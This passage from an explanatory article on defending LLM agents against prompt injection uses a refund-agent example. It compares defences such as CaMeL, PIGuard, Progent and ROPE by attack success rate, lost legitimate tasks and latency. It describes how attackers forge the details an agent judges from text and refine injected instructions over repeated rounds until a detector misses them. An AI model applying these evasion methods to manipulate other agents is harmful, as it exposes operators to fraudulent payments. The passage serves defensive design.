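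When senders are honest, weighing their messages is usually better than excluding them. For example, an unsigned message from a stranger saying that the refund software pays some customers twice could save the shop thousands of dollars. If B's harness discards the message, nobody will investigate. B can instead give it enough weight to justify checking the payment server, but not enough to justify making a payment.

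An attacker who knows the six factors can invent a run number, claim that the report was made at once, and leave out the suspicious request to hurry. The attacker controls any factor that B judges from the text alone. Attackers can also improve their messages by trial and error. In *AutoDojo*, a model rewrote each attack over six rounds, learning only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a program that judges whether text looks like an injected instruction, blocked all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL, which doesn't judge how text looks, blocked every attack of both kinds in the banking and messaging tests. In the travel tests, about 5% succeeded at worst.

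A human judge who weighs evidence freely can also be persuaded, but a party can't present the same case to that judge a thousand times with small changes, as an attacker can with an agent. B's operator should therefore use fixed exclusions where an attacker could gain from repeated attempts and code can apply the test, for example when a grant is missing or an account number comes from the wrong source. Weighing is safer where the likely problem is an honest mistake, or where a message can lead only to a further check.

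### What strict checking costs

Every exclusion also stops some legitimate work. Ma and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks each model completed when it was not under attack, first without a defence and then with CaMeL.

| Model | Banking | Messaging | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% → 38% | 81% → 24% | 60% → 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94% → 38% | 95% → 19% | 80% → 60% |
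| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% → 44% | 95% → 24% | 55% → 55% |

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. The models in *AutoDojo*'s main comparison were mostly small and cheap, and may have written worse plans than a stronger model would. Each set of tests had only about 20 tasks, so the individual percentages are rough.

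Part of the loss is probably built into the design. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, a planner that can't read the list can't plan the work. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most defences could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. These tasks are also the most dangerous without a defence. On GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 88% of cases when the user left the action itself to outside text, compared with 43% when the user specified everything. An operator can reduce both problems by giving B a narrow job, such as "pay valid refunds from this queue" instead of "deal with whatever A asks", so that much less depends on A's message.

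Strict designs can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. At that rate, a refund that normally takes ten seconds could take between 100 seconds and about 17 minutes.

Other designs reduce task completion less, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the work. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools the user's request seems to need, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points in the tests above. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 47% to 7%. ROPE, which allows a sensitive detail such as an account number only if it traces back to the user, lowered that rate only to 43%, and at most 3% of attacks succeeded. Some of ROPE's designers also wrote *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be welcome.

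The earlier losses of $120 for a wrong refund and $15 for a wrong refusal give a rough idea of when strict checking is worth it. Suppose B used Gemini 2.5 Flash and its rates matched those in the travel tests. For every 1,000 honest requests, CaMeL would leave 350 more undone, which would cost $5,250. It would also cut the success rate of attacks from about 51% to 1%, saving an average of $60 per attack. CaMeL would therefore pay for itself if B received more than about 88 attacks for every 1,000 honest requests.

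The answer is very different with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rates from the messaging tests. Even the more successful attack worked only 3.8% of the time without a defence, while CaMeL would leave 714 more honest requests undone. CaMeL would be worth using only if B received more than two attacks for every honest request. That threshold would be far lower if a successful attack could empty the shop's account instead of taking $120.
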